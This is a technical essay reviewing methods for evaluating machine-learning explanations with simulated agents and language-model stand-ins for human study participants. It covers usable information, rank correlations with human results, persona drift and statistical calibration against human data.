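No choice of weights gets all four cases right. The two cases with an output of 1 require *w*₁ + *b* and *w*₂ + *b* to be positive, so their sum, *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, must also be positive. In the other two cases, neither *b* nor *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* can be positive, so the same sum cannot be positive. The agent can get at most three cases right, for example by answering 1 whenever at least one bit is 1.

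If an explanation reveals the output, the agent can copy it and get all four right. This is leakage, but an explanation doesn't have to leak the whole answer to be useful. Suppose it says only whether both bits are 1, so that *z* = *x*₁*x*₂. An agent that saw only *z* would still get at most three cases right. With the input as well, it can answer 1 when *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 2*z* is above one half:

| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Output | Best linear rule without *z* | Linear rule with *z* |
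|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 (wrong) | 0 |

An ideal reasoner gets all four right from the two bits alone. The explanation saves the linear agent a multiplication it cannot do.

### Information an agent can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) provides a measure for this kind of help. It starts from the data processing inequality, a principle of information theory. If *X* is some data, *Y* is what one wants to predict and *t* is any computation, then *t*(*X*) cannot contain more information about *Y* than *X* does. By this standard, an encrypted message contains as much information as the decrypted text, because unlimited computation could recover the text, even though decryption makes the message far more useful to any real reader.

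Xu and colleagues therefore limit the predictor to a set of models *V*, such as all linear models or all neural networks of a given size. The remaining uncertainty about *Y* is the lowest average loss that any model *f* in the set can achieve:

*H_V*(*Y* | *X*) = min over *f* in *V* of E[ −log *f*(*y* | *x*) ]

The usable information is the reduction in that loss compared with having no data:

*I_V*(*X* → *Y*) = *H_V*(*Y*) − *H_V*(*Y* | *X*)

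Computation can increase this measure if *V* is limited, but not if *V* contains every possible model, in which case it is the standard measure of information. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026), which proposes another measure for observers with limited computing power, treats the older principle that computation cannot increase information as a seeming paradox for the same reason.

An explanation method is a computation of this kind. For exclusive-or, let *V* be the logistic models, which turn a linear score into a probability. With the two bits alone, the best of them gives every case a probability of one half. Its loss is 1 bit, the same as with no data, so the usable information is zero. Adding *z* allows the loss to fall as close to zero as desired, so the usable information is 1 bit. (The three-out-of-four rule does not help here. When all four cases are equally common, any logistic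 model that follows it pays more for its one confident mistake than it gains on the other three.)

This is close to what a SimEval measures, because Chen and colleagues train their agents to minimise the same loss. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version, the information in one variable that a model can use beyond what it gets from another. For an explanation *Z* and a data point *X*, this would be

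*H_V*(*Y* | *X*) − *H_V*(*Y* | *X*, *Z*)

The difference in accuracy between an agent given the explanation and the baseline agent estimates the same quantity, using accuracy instead of loss.

An agent's accuracy differs from usable information in two ways. First, usable information is defined using the best model in the set, while an agent has to find a good one from limited examples. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of estimating usable information from a sample. Halving the bound typically takes four times as many examples, and the bound is larger for more complex sets of models. Second, usable information can't be negative, because every set has to include the option of ignoring the data. An explanation can lower a trained agent's accuracy if the agent fails to learn that a column is irrelevant.

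### One base model or many

The redundancy proof assumes a single base model. If the model changes from question to question, the explanation depends on the input, the prediction and the model. The first premise then fails, and the explanation can contain information that cannot be inferred from the input.

| Use case | Base model | What an ideal reasoner could gain from the explanation |
|---|---|---|
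| Predicting the output (census data) | The same for every question | Nothing |
| Effect of changing one feature | New for every question | The direction of the effect with LIME, much less with SHAP or a GAM |
| Errors in training data | New for every question | Traces of training data that are not on the screen |
| Fraud | The same for every question | Nothing |

In the fixed-model rows, the agent with an explanation and the baseline agent have the same theoretical limit. The difference between their scores shows how much closer the explanation brings a particular agent to that limit. With enough data and capacity, every agent would reach the limit and all the explanations would tie, so a very capable agent may be unable to distinguish a useful explanation from a useless one. In the census simulation, the agent without explanations was still improving at 1,000 observations.

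Chen and colleagues varied the base model for the single-feature question to prevent memorisation. This also changes what the test measures, because the agent needs information about a model it has never seen.

Training-data errors are a less clear case. An explanation of one person's prediction reflects the whole training set, so it can contain evidence of an error even when that person's data contain none. When each observation includes 1,000 people, the data alone are enough to detect the error, and the explanation mainly makes it easier to find.

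The model also varies in Guo and colleagues' toxicity audit, even though their proof assumes a fixed one. They assigned the prompts at random, so a prompt is no evidence about which model responded to it. Yet in their framework, the benchmark for the input is an upper limit on the value of any explanation. Their procedure preserves this limit by grouping inputs only within sets that share a prediction and a similar explanation. The input groups therefore contain the explanation's information by construction, so the calculation cannot show that the explanation was redundant.

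Whether a model counts as fixed depends on who is using it. A loan officer who has seen thousands of decisions by the same lender is much like an agent trained on one base model. An applicant new to that lender doesn't know which of many possible formulas it uses. He could learn a lot from LIME's weights, which might add very little to what the officer already knows. A simulation of the applicant should therefore use many base models, while a simulation of the officer should use one.

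The same distinction applies when the explanations come from other examples, as in the studies where a language model received 10 or 20 explained cases before a new one. The base model was fixed, but a few cases are not enough to identify it, and explanations can rule out possibilities that the outputs alone cannot.

### From the agent to a person

People and small neural networks have different limitations. Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of imperfect decision-maker that could benefit from a redundant explanation.

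The first has a noisy view of the data, perhaps because she can't study all of it. An explanation helps her if its connection with the answer is easier to learn than that of the raw features. The second knows the probabilities but chooses erratically. An explanation can help her judge when the prediction is likely to be right, so she can follow it then. Suppose she is right 70% of the time on her own, and an explanation lets her recognise predictions that are 90% likely to be right. If she follows these nine times out of ten, she will be right about 88% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7), assuming her own mistakes are unrelated to the model's.

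Time pressure makes the first kind of limit worse. Martin and colleagues expect agents and fraud analysts to differ partly because analysts lack the time to examine every item as a model would. A short explanation may therefore be more useful to an analyst than to the agent, or less useful if the analyst has no time to read it.

Complexity usually favours the agent over a person. A longer explanation may contain more information, which an agent with enough data can use even when a person can't follow it. Chen and colleagues advise discounting an agent's accuracy when the explanation is complex, but they don't say by how much, so two researchers with the same scores could choose different explanations for their user studies.

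The interface can change what information a person receives. Lai and Tan's heatmaps used darker shades of blue for larger weights but did not show whether a word counted towards "genuine" or "fake", because that could have revealed the prediction. An agent given the signed weights would have information that the people in the study did not. Rong and colleagues conclude from their survey that interactive models have positive effects on users, but a SimEval agent gets one fixed observation and can't request more. Chen and colleagues treat the interface as outside the scope of their method, and kept it simple in their own studies to reduce its effect.

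Prior knowledge is harder to set aside. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) argues that explanations work only in combination with people's intuitions about the task, and that researchers should state and measure those intuitions. For example, a heatmap over a prostate scan is more useful to someone who knows where the prostate is and that dark areas can indicate a tumour. Guo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. Someone who knows nothing about how the features or predictions relate to the truth cannot judge whether a prediction is right unless the explanation directly gives the probability that it is.

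A trained agent gets the equivalent of this knowledge from labelled examples. It may learn more than a newcomer knows, or less than an expert with information outside the dataset. Guo and colleagues propose a partial check for whether experts have such information. If an ideal decision-maker that already has the model's input performs better when it also gets people's decisions, those people know something that the input does not contain.

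Cognitive biases can stop people from acting on the information they are given. Lai and Tan varied the accuracy figure shown with a model's predictions, and found that people followed the predictions more often with a figure than without one, even when the stated accuracy was poor. Expressing the figure as a frequency, such as 5 out of 10, helped people take it into account. A SimEval leaves out such biases. Chen and colleagues defend this omission by arguing that a SimEval should inform user studies, not replace them. That is reasonable when a SimEval is used to filter explanations, provided that the omitted factors don't change which ones pass.

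### Misleading explanations and weak agents

An agent can use any consistent association between the explanation and the answer, whether or not the explanation is true, so it can score as well with reversed LIME weights as with the correct ones. Flipping the signs turns either version into the other, so by Blackwell's theorem both are equally useful to an ideal decision-maker. But on the single-feature question, the accuracy of a person who assumed the reversed signs were correct would fall from nearly 100% to nearly 0%.

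The faithfulness check that Chen and colleagues recommend would detect the reversed signs, but not the misreading of correct SHAP scores as directions of change. They add that their own study used well-known methods and did not look for explanations that would work for the agent but mislead people.

The opposite error is a low score for a useful explanation. Martin and colleagues warn that their choice of agent or training procedure may fail to extract information that the explanation contains. Chen and colleagues concede that people still learn much better than machines in many domains, where an agent would fail to measure an explanation's usefulness. Trying several kinds of agent reduces the risk, but the agents may share a weakness. For example, models trained only on a table of numbers cannot detect that a billing address is a prison, whatever their architecture.

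### Is predictiveness necessary or sufficient?

An explanation can be highly predictive and still not help people. In the missing-values task, the agent did clearly better than guessing when given LIME explanations, but people given them did no better than chance. Chen and colleagues also set aside a class of user studies in which the explanation is known to contain everything needed for a perfect score. These studies measure how well people can read such explanations, which would be pointless if the information alone were enough.

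Information can help people even if it doesn't raise an agent's accuracy. A statement that the base model is 87% accurate could not raise an agent's score, because it is the same for every question and the agent would already have learned from its labelled examples how far to trust the prediction. Lai and Tan found that a statement of this kind substantially raised people's accuracy. Random heatmaps also helped people, but they would be of no use to an agent with the full review.

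Guo and colleagues make a similar point against SimEvals, arguing that a signal with little direct information may be more useful if it leads people to make better use of what they know. Chen and colleagues' agents usually received the data point as well as the explanation, so Guo and colleagues are not quite right to describe SimEvals as measuring the information that an explanation conveys in isolation. But their objection still holds, because an accuracy statement gives the agent no information beyond what is in the data point.

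These counterexamples are limited because a display that only makes people follow the model more often can raise their accuracy to the model's own but not above it, and with a poor model it would lower their accuracy. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) consider a higher standard, complementary performance, in which a person with AI does better than either alone. They argue that explanations help people reach it when they let people check the AI's advice, as when someone who knows the rules of a maze checks a proposed route. Guo and colleagues dispute that explanations have to be verifiable to be useful. The random heatmaps support their view if "useful" means any improvement over seeing the prediction alone, but not if it means complementary performance.

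The explanation, the rest of the screen and the person's own knowledge must still together contain enough information to answer the question. SHAP scores fail this weaker requirement on the saddle functions, where the 62.5% limit applies to people without outside knowledge as well as to agents. A study of that task can therefore safely drop SHAP.

A low score is much weaker evidence without a proven limit of this kind. The baseline agent in the missing-values task, for example, often missed an error that the data alone could reveal. Before rejecting an explanation, a researcher can search the observations for near-identical pairs with opposite answers. If there are many, the observations probably lack the necessary information, but if there are few, the agent may have failed to learn the task.

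## Language models as simulated study participants

A trained agent has to learn from labelled examples what an explanation means, and it can fail. A large language model can follow written instructions instead. If a researcher states in the prompt that LIME's weights are points per thousand dollars, the model can apply them to the first applicant, as a loan officer would, and it has already learned something about debt from its training text. A researcher can therefore describe a user study in a prompt and have a language model, called an LLM participant, answer in place of a person.

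In the forward-simulation studies, language models predicted a base model's output. An LLM participant can also rate how helpful an explanation is, state whether it would follow advice, or work through a task over several rounds. It might also react to a misleading explanation more as a person would. A trained agent learns to correct for reversed LIME weights, but a language model without labelled examples would presumably take the signs at face value and get the answers wrong, which would alert the researcher. None of the studies below tested this.

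An LLM participant's score is harder to interpret than a trained agent's. More training data brings an agent closer to the limit of what the information allows, but nothing does the same for an LLM participant. The LLM may fail to use information in its prompt, as Qwen3-14B did in Guo and colleagues' toxicity audit, or it may answer from prior knowledge and ignore the explanation. Whatever its accuracy, only a comparison with people can show that it behaves like a person.

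### Seven models repeat one study

Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) made the first comparison of this kind for explanations in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*. They repeated a study by Celar and Byrne, who had compared causal explanations, which name the cause of a prediction, with counterfactual ones. Some participants judged whether a driver was over the legal alcohol limit, a familiar topic, and others judged whether a chemical was safe, an unfamiliar one. Participants rated the helpfulness of 16 explanations, predicted the app's output for 16 new cases without explanations, and stated their confidence in each prediction.

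Each of the three measures has three statistical results: the effects of familiarity and explanation type, and the interaction between them. The best two of the seven language models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o mini, matched the human study on six of these nine results. All the models did best on the prediction task and worst on confidence. The larger Qwen 2 model matched more results than the smaller one, but the larger Llama 3 model matched fewer, so size did not reliably predict performance.

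Matching six out of nine results is modest. If each match were a coin toss, a model would match at least six about a quarter of the time, and at least one of seven independent models would do so 87% of the time. This is only a rough comparison, because the nine results are related and each can be non-significant or significant in either direction. GPT-4o mini's answers also only partly met the assumptions of the statistical test, so Bombassei De Bona and colleagues drew no strong conclusions from them.

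The set-up also affected agreement with the human results. The team tested each model with and without a memory of its earlier answers, and either treated each run as a separate participant or averaged several runs into one participant. Averaging improved agreement in 11 of 14 combinations of model and memory setting and made no difference in the other three. But it also reduces random variation, which makes any difference between conditions easier to detect. Whether a simulated effect is significant therefore depends partly on how many runs the researcher averages, a choice with no equivalent in a study of people.

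### Five purposes for an explanation

Kenny and colleagues broadened the test to 14 language models and five purposes that an explanation can serve, including the one covered by the study of healthcare professionals described earlier. For each purpose, they defined a metric that applies equally to people and language models, which is the average of some outcome after participants have used the explanation.

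The human results come from studies by Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), Warren and colleagues (2024), Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), Tominaga and colleagues (2024), and Herlocker and colleagues (2000), in the order of the table.

| Purpose | Metric | What people did | What the language models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model improvement | Quality of the base model after someone revises it | Edited training data with the help of one of three dashboards | Made five attempts to improve a diabetes classifier |
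| Teaching | Score on new cases after learning from explanations | Learned to make predictions about blood alcohol | Learned an invented rule with five unnamed features |
| Reliance | Accuracy of the person and the AI together | Predicted incomes and professions | Did the same with reconstructed cases |
| Recourse | Whether someone follows the advice, times its benefit | Rated their willingness to carry out plans for reversing a loan refusal | Rated 200 plans for 39 applicants |
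| Engagement | Use of the system, such as time spent on it | Rated how likely they were to see a recommended film | Did the same for six of the 21 original explanations |

(The recourse studies measured only willingness, so the benefit did not affect the results.)

Kenny and colleagues judged a language model by whether its scores put the explanations in the same order as people's scores did, even if the scores themselves differed. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. In the teaching study, for example, people were right 63.6% of the time after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% after none. A language model that scored 90%, 80% and 70% in those conditions would have a correlation of 1.

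| Purpose | Conditions ranked | Average correlation | Range across models | Models with the exact human order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 6 | 0.76 | 0.41 to 0.90 | 0 |
| Teaching | 3 | 0.71 | −0.50 to 1.00 | 8 |
| Reliance (income task) | 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 to 1.00 | 4 |
| Model improvement | 3 | 0.57 | −0.50 to 1.00 | 6 |
| Recourse | none | 0.51 | 0.15 to 0.76 | not applicable |
| All five | | 0.65 | 0.31 to 0.88 | |

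GPT-5 mini had the highest overall correlation, 0.88, and Gemma 3 27B had the lowest, 0.31. Only Gemma's overall score had a 95% interval that included zero. Kenny and colleagues recommend OpenAI and Qwen models based on these results, but there is little evidence for the differences between models. GPT-5 scored 0.71, and most of GPT-5 mini's lead over it comes from two places where GPT-5 swapped a pair of neighbouring conditions. In a ranking of three conditions, one such swap lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.5.

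### When wrong scores give the right order

A language model can be wrong about every explanation and still rank them correctly. Let *μ_H*(*i*) be people's average score with explanation *i*, and *μ_M*(*i*) the language model's. The model's error is *ε*(*i*) = *μ_M*(*i*) − *μ_H*(*i*). If people do better with explanation *i* than with *j*, the difference between the model's two scores is

*μ_M*(*i*) − *μ_M*(*j*) = [*μ_H*(*i*) − *μ_H*(*j*)] + [*ε*(*i*) − *ε*(*j*)]

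Any error that both scores share cancels out. The model is therefore certain to preserve the human order if

|*ε*(*i*) − *ε*(*j*)| < *μ_H*(*i*) − *μ_H*(*j*)

Kenny and colleagues compare this to two badly calibrated thermometers, which can still show which of two rooms is warmer. In the teaching study, the gap between counterfactual and causal explanations is 2.2 points for human participants. The errors in the table are made up.

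| Errors in points (counterfactual, causal) | Model's score, counterfactual | Model's score, causal | Human order |
|---|---|---|---|
| +20, +19 | 83.6% | 80.4% | Kept |
| +15, +20 | 78.6% | 81.4% | Reversed |
| +25, +15 | 88.6% | 76.4% | Kept |
| +34.4, +36.6 | 98% | 98% | Lost |

In the third row, the errors differ by far more than 2.2 points, but the order is still correct because the difference favours the explanation people did better with. The condition is therefore sufficient for the correct order, but not necessary.

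The last row shows a ceiling effect. A model that does almost perfectly with either explanation leaves no gap to measure. Something similar happened when the language models had to identify people's professions from their biographies. They did so well without help that an explanation could add little. Poché and colleagues' simulators took the same shortcut when they classified biographies themselves instead of predicting the base model's output. Kenny and colleagues therefore treat the income task as their main test of reliance. (Their appendix instead describes an average over both tasks, so it is unclear whether the biographies affect the reported intervals.)

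A researcher cannot check the condition in advance, because calculating the errors requires the human scores that the simulation is supposed to replace. Running the simulation more times doesn't help either, because a language model's ranking can be wrong even after it stabilizes. The ranking stabilizes quickly. With 100 samples per condition, Kenny and colleagues recovered 93.4% of the comparisons found in their full data, and with 300 samples they recovered 96.7%.

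Across 26 pairs of conditions, the share of language models that reproduced the human order tended to rise with the size of the gap in the human results (a correlation of 0.54). This is only a rough pattern, because the pairs overlap and 14 of them come from the film study. It suggests that LLM participants are most dependable for differences between explanations that a small pilot study with people would also detect.

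### How much the correlations prove

A random order of three untied conditions is exactly right one time in six and correlates positively with the right order half the time. Three of the five purposes used three conditions, which makes 42 comparisons for 14 models. Random orders would produce about 7 exact matches and 21 positive correlations, while the language models produced 18 and 39. If the 42 results were independent, they would be overwhelming evidence that the models did better than chance, but the models received nearly identical prompts and probably learned from much of the same text. If all 14 had agreed with each other on every order, chance would produce positive correlations for all three purposes one time in eight. The real strength of the evidence is somewhere between these extremes.

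The film study is more informative because it has six conditions. People rated one of its explanations much lower than the rest, at an average of 3.94 out of 7, while the other five conditions averaged between 4.93 and 5.25. A language model that ranked this explanation last and ordered the others at random would have an average correlation of about 0.43. The actual average was 0.76, so the models also reproduced some of the order among the other five.

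The recourse score is the correlation between how little a plan would change about the applicant's situation and how willing the language model is to carry it out, so it doesn't measure agreement with people. People's willingness was only moderately related to the size of the change. A model with a correlation of 0.76 could therefore be less like people than one with 0.4, even though it contributes more to the overall average of 0.65.

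In the teaching task, some explanations gave the language models more information than others. Every model received the same five labelled cases, but counterfactual explanations added an altered version of each case with the opposite label, making ten labelled cases in all. Almost any learner would benefit from the extra cases, even one otherwise unlike people. The result is still useful for choosing between explanations, but a trained agent might have produced the same result.

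On the reliance task, participants in the control condition saw neither an explanation nor the AI's prediction, so a difference from the control could be due to the prediction, the explanation or both. This matters because in the fraud study, the score alone made analysts faster, and adding explanations did not reduce their losses. Only the comparison between the two kinds of explanation, similar cases and feature scores, avoids the problem, because both came with the AI's prediction.

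Kenny and colleagues also had to reconstruct the reliance, recourse and engagement tasks because they could not get the original materials, and they replaced the alcohol task because language models probably know the formula behind it. A wrong order could come from these changes rather than from the language model. The human orders are also uncertain because some of the human differences may not be statistically significant, but Kenny and colleagues treat these orders as fixed.

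Kenny and colleagues ran two checks that partly answer other objections. When they replaced a few words in each teaching prompt with synonyms, GPT-5 mini's most common answer changed for only 2 of 150 combinations of question and condition. They also asked GPT-4o to recall the published ratings from the film study, and its answers correlated only weakly with the actual ratings (0.21). GPT-4o was probably not reciting the published results, but other models or prompts might reveal more memorization.

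### Trouble with improving a model

Model improvement had the lowest average correlation of the four purposes that had a human ranking for comparison. In each of five attempts, a language model chose which features to keep and which patients to exclude from the training data. Kenny and colleagues then retrained the classifier and reported its new accuracy.

To find out what went wrong, they had a language model review 420 of the fourth attempts:

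| Result of the fourth attempt | Share |
|---|---|
| Better than everything before it | 9.5% |
| Tied with the previous best | 15.7% |
| Worse than the previous best | 74.8% |

In 21% of the responses, the reasoning contradicted numbers, rules or settings in the prompt. In 16%, the language model misreported an earlier attempt or repeated one that had not worked. These errors don't explain the poor results, because responses with them set a new best 9.1% of the time, and the others 9.6% of the time. A language model that made fewer of these errors might therefore not have improved the classifier any more often.

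The measure of success was unreliable. Each accuracy score came from 116 patients, so a difference of one patient changed it by 0.86 percentage points, and 19 of the 40 new best scores beat the previous best by exactly one patient. The final result was the best of five attempts on the same 116 patients, so it partly reflects luck. Scoring the chosen version on new patients would remove this bias. With so much noise, the order of the three dashboards could easily change between sets of runs. For three of the 14 language models, the 95% interval for the correlation covered the whole possible range, from −1 to 1.

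### Relying on an AI's answer

Getting the order right is also a low standard if the researcher needs to know how much people will rely on an AI. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) compared language models with 50 people from an earlier study, Rel-A.I. The people saw a question and the beginning of an AI's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and decided whether to use the answer or look it up themselves. The questions covered five subjects and the wording expressed strong, moderate or weak certainty, which gives 15 rates of reliance, one for each combination of subject and certainty. The study concerns expressions of certainty, not explanations of a model, but explanations are also meant to help people decide whether to rely on an AI.

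In the main comparison, Wang and Hu had four language models choose between two options labelled A and B. They swapped the labels and averaged the results, because language models can favour one letter. The table gives some of the reliance rates.

| | Mathematics, strong | Mathematics, weak | Law, strong | Law, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90.1% | 14.6% | 83.3% | 7.3% |
| Mistral Small | 43.2% | 13.5% | 33.4% | 7.3% |
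| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.2% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 37.1% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

Mistral Small came closest to the human rates, with an average error of 22.5 percentage points. Wang and Hu also tested how well the language models estimated the differences between subjects, such as the 6.8 points between mathematics and law when the wording is certain:

| Source of the estimate | Average error in the differences between subjects |
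|---|---|
| Another sample of 50 people (calculated) | 3.5 points |
| Assuming that subject makes no difference | 4.6 points |
| Mistral Small | 8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.1 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 19.6 points |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20.0 points |

A researcher would have done better assuming that the subject doesn't matter than asking any of the four models. Yet Qwen2.5 72B's rank correlation with people across the 15 rates was 0.87, almost as high as the best overall score in Kenny and colleagues' benchmark. The correlation was high because wording has a very large effect on people, and the model also relied more on confidently worded answers. Ranking the conditions by the human average for each wording, ignoring subject, gives a correlation of 0.94. A high rank correlation can therefore reflect one obvious contrast and hide large errors in subtler ones.

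There is some evidence that Qwen2.5 7B agrees with humans on the direction of differences between subjects. Only 8 of the 30 human differences are clearly distinguishable from zero, and the model got the direction right for 7 of them. But all eight are between a mathematical subject and one of the humanities, so a general tendency to rely on mathematical answers would be enough to produce this result. Randomly reassigning the names of the five subjects would do at least as well 10% of the time.

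Better prompts did not reliably help. In a separate test with sampled answers, Wang and Hu gave a small model, Phi 3.5 mini, personas that differed in traits such as the habit of checking answers. Its average error in the reliance rates fell from 37.8 to 20.0 points, but its error in the differences between subjects, which matters more for choosing between designs, rose from 10.3 to 17.2 points.

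They also varied the AI's stated specialty while keeping the question the same. Across all questions, Mistral Small relied on confident answers from a mathematics AI and a law AI about equally. But it relied on them 13.3 points more when the specialty matched the question's subject, an effect that an average over all questions would have hidden. The human data cannot show whether people do this too.

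These results compare open models of at most 72 billion parameters with one study of 50 people. Wang and Hu also had to guess which wording went with which question. More recent models might do better, and *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) offers some support for this. In that experiment, 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10, and 244 of them also saw an AI's verdict on each headline. Three language models answered in their place, using each person's political affiliation and, where available, other details such as age.

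| | Share of variance due to the AI's verdicts | Gap between headlines from one's own side and the other side |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.3% | 0.50 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.2% | 0.43 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1% | 0.18 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 16.8% | about 0 |

All three language models reproduced the direction of the verdicts' effect, but only GPT-5.2 was close to the human results on both measures. Llama's figure for the verdicts is more than 50 times the human one. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the measure is a share of variance and a language model whose answers vary less than people's gets a higher figure for the same change in ratings. Hoq and Weninger conclude that language models can indicate whether an effect exists and in which direction, but not necessarily how large it is.

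### Participants who change between conditions

Errors threaten a ranking of explanations when they differ from one explanation to another. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes one way such errors arise. A researcher may give the LLM participants in every condition the same persona, such as a 30-year-old man. The persona leaves out almost everything else about him, so the language model fills in the gaps from the rest of the prompt, including the condition being tested. In the paper's example, the man talks to one of two AI health coaches. The language model may answer as a serious athlete if the coach is technical, but as someone less active if the coach is more general.

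The format of an explanation could also change the kind of participant a language model simulates. A table of LIME weights might lead the model to answer like a data scientist, while a plain sentence might lead it to answer like a layperson. If the model does better with the table, the table may be a better explanation, or it may have led the model to simulate a more expert participant. In an experiment with people, random assignment makes the groups similar on average, and an explanation can't change the background a person had before seeing it.

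Let *L* be the traits in the persona, *X* all the participant's traits and *A* the condition. Random assignment ensures that *P*(*X* | *A*, *L*) is the same in every condition. With a language model, this distribution may differ between conditions, so Lin and colleagues liken a simulated experiment to an observational study, in which the groups may differ from the start.

To detect the problem, they ask each simulated participant about something that the condition could not have changed, such as race. They then measure how far the answers differ between conditions *A* = 0 and *A* = 1, using the total variation distance:

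½ Σ | *P*(*z* | *A* = 1, *L*) − *P*(*z* | *A* = 0, *L*) |, with the sum over all possible answers *z*

If 60% of the simulated participants who see LIME weights report a degree in statistics, and 40% of those who see a sentence do, the distance between the two groups is 0.2. Sampling noise alone makes this distance larger than zero, so a researcher could compare it with the distance between two batches from the same condition. Lin and colleagues found signs of this drift in several families of language models.

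Their remedy is to make the persona more specific:

1. Run the simulation in both conditions and ask the participant about a relevant trait, such as training in statistics.
2. Pick one answer at random from all those given in either condition.
3. Add it to the persona and run both conditions again.
4. Repeat with further traits until the distance is small.

This reduced the bias when the added traits were relevant to both the condition and the outcome. Less relevant traits had inconsistent effects and sometimes made the bias worse. Choosing relevant traits therefore takes some understanding of why people might respond differently to the explanations. Kenny and colleagues did not run this kind of check, and their prompts for the reliance task describe the participant only as having some technical knowledge of machine learning.

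### Calibration against human data

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of justifying conclusions about people from simulated answers. In heuristic validation, researchers show that a language model agrees with people in some studies and assume that it will do so in similar ones. The work of Bombassei De Bona and colleagues and of Kenny and colleagues can support such arguments. In statistical calibration, researchers collect human answers in the study itself and use them to correct the simulated ones.

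Hullman and colleagues argue that heuristic validation can guide exploratory research but cannot guarantee an unbiased result. Simulated answers could simply replace human ones only if two conditions held. First, the language model must not have trained on the studies being simulated, or its agreement with people on those studies will overstate its agreement elsewhere. Second, its errors must leave the quantity of interest unchanged. If that quantity is the difference between two explanations, the errors must be equal, *ε*(*i*) = *ε*(*j*), which is a stricter condition than the one for preserving their order.

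An analysis can be biased even when a language model's individual answers are highly accurate. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which a language model's labels were 90% accurate. An analysis based on these labels had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. This happened because the errors were too closely related to the variables in the analysis.

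False positives are a particular danger in research on explanations because many user studies of explanations find no effect, as with the fraud analysts. Cui and colleagues, whose work Hullman and colleagues also review, used language models to simulate 156 psychology and management experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant among people. Similar false positives in a simulated study of explanations would lead researchers to recommend useless ones, and a rank correlation would not reveal the error because it cannot show that all the explanations are equally good.

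Calibration deals with such errors by measuring them. In one method, prediction-powered inference, *n* people take part and a language model simulates each of them. It also simulates *N* further participants from the same population. If *Yᵢ* is a person's answer, *f*(*Xᵢ*) the simulated answer for the same person and *f*(*X̃ⱼ*) the answer of an additional simulated participant, the estimated average is

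(1/*n*) Σ *Yᵢ* − *λ* [ (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*Xᵢ*) − (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*X̃ⱼ*) ]

Suppose 100 people have an average accuracy of 64% with an explanation. The language model scores 84% when it simulates those 100 people and 86% when it simulates 1,000 others. With *λ* = 1, the estimate is 64 − (84 − 86) = 66%. The language model's 20-point error cancels out, leaving its evidence that the 100 people were slightly below average for their population. The method sets *λ* to make the estimate as precise as possible. If the simulated answers don't help predict the real ones, *λ* will be close to zero and the estimate will be close to the human average.

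The method does not require an accurate language model, but it helps more when the model is accurate. So far the benefit has been small. Broska and colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones, and the result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions. In another application, with 100 human answers to each of two surveys, the gain was at most 14%. At that rate, the method would make a user study with 80 people about as precise as one with 91.

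For explanations, the more serious limitation is that calibration needs data from people in every condition. If a language model overestimates accuracy by 20 points with LIME, its error with SHAP may be different. One variant trains a second model to predict the error from the details of each case. It could in principle extend the correction to an untested explanation, but only by assuming that the error follows the same pattern there. Wang and Hu could not try calibration because the Rel-A.I. team had published only 15 averages, and testing a correction on the same averages used to fit it would not have shown whether it worked.

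A researcher who wants to screen explanations before recruiting anyone therefore has to use uncorrected simulations and then run a study with people. Hullman and colleagues consider this the less risky use of language models, but they expect the rankings to be less precise than they look. In one set of simulated experiments, a language model got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. Hullman and colleagues suggest that researchers publish their simulated results alongside the human results, which would show over time how large a simulated difference must be to be likely to hold for people.
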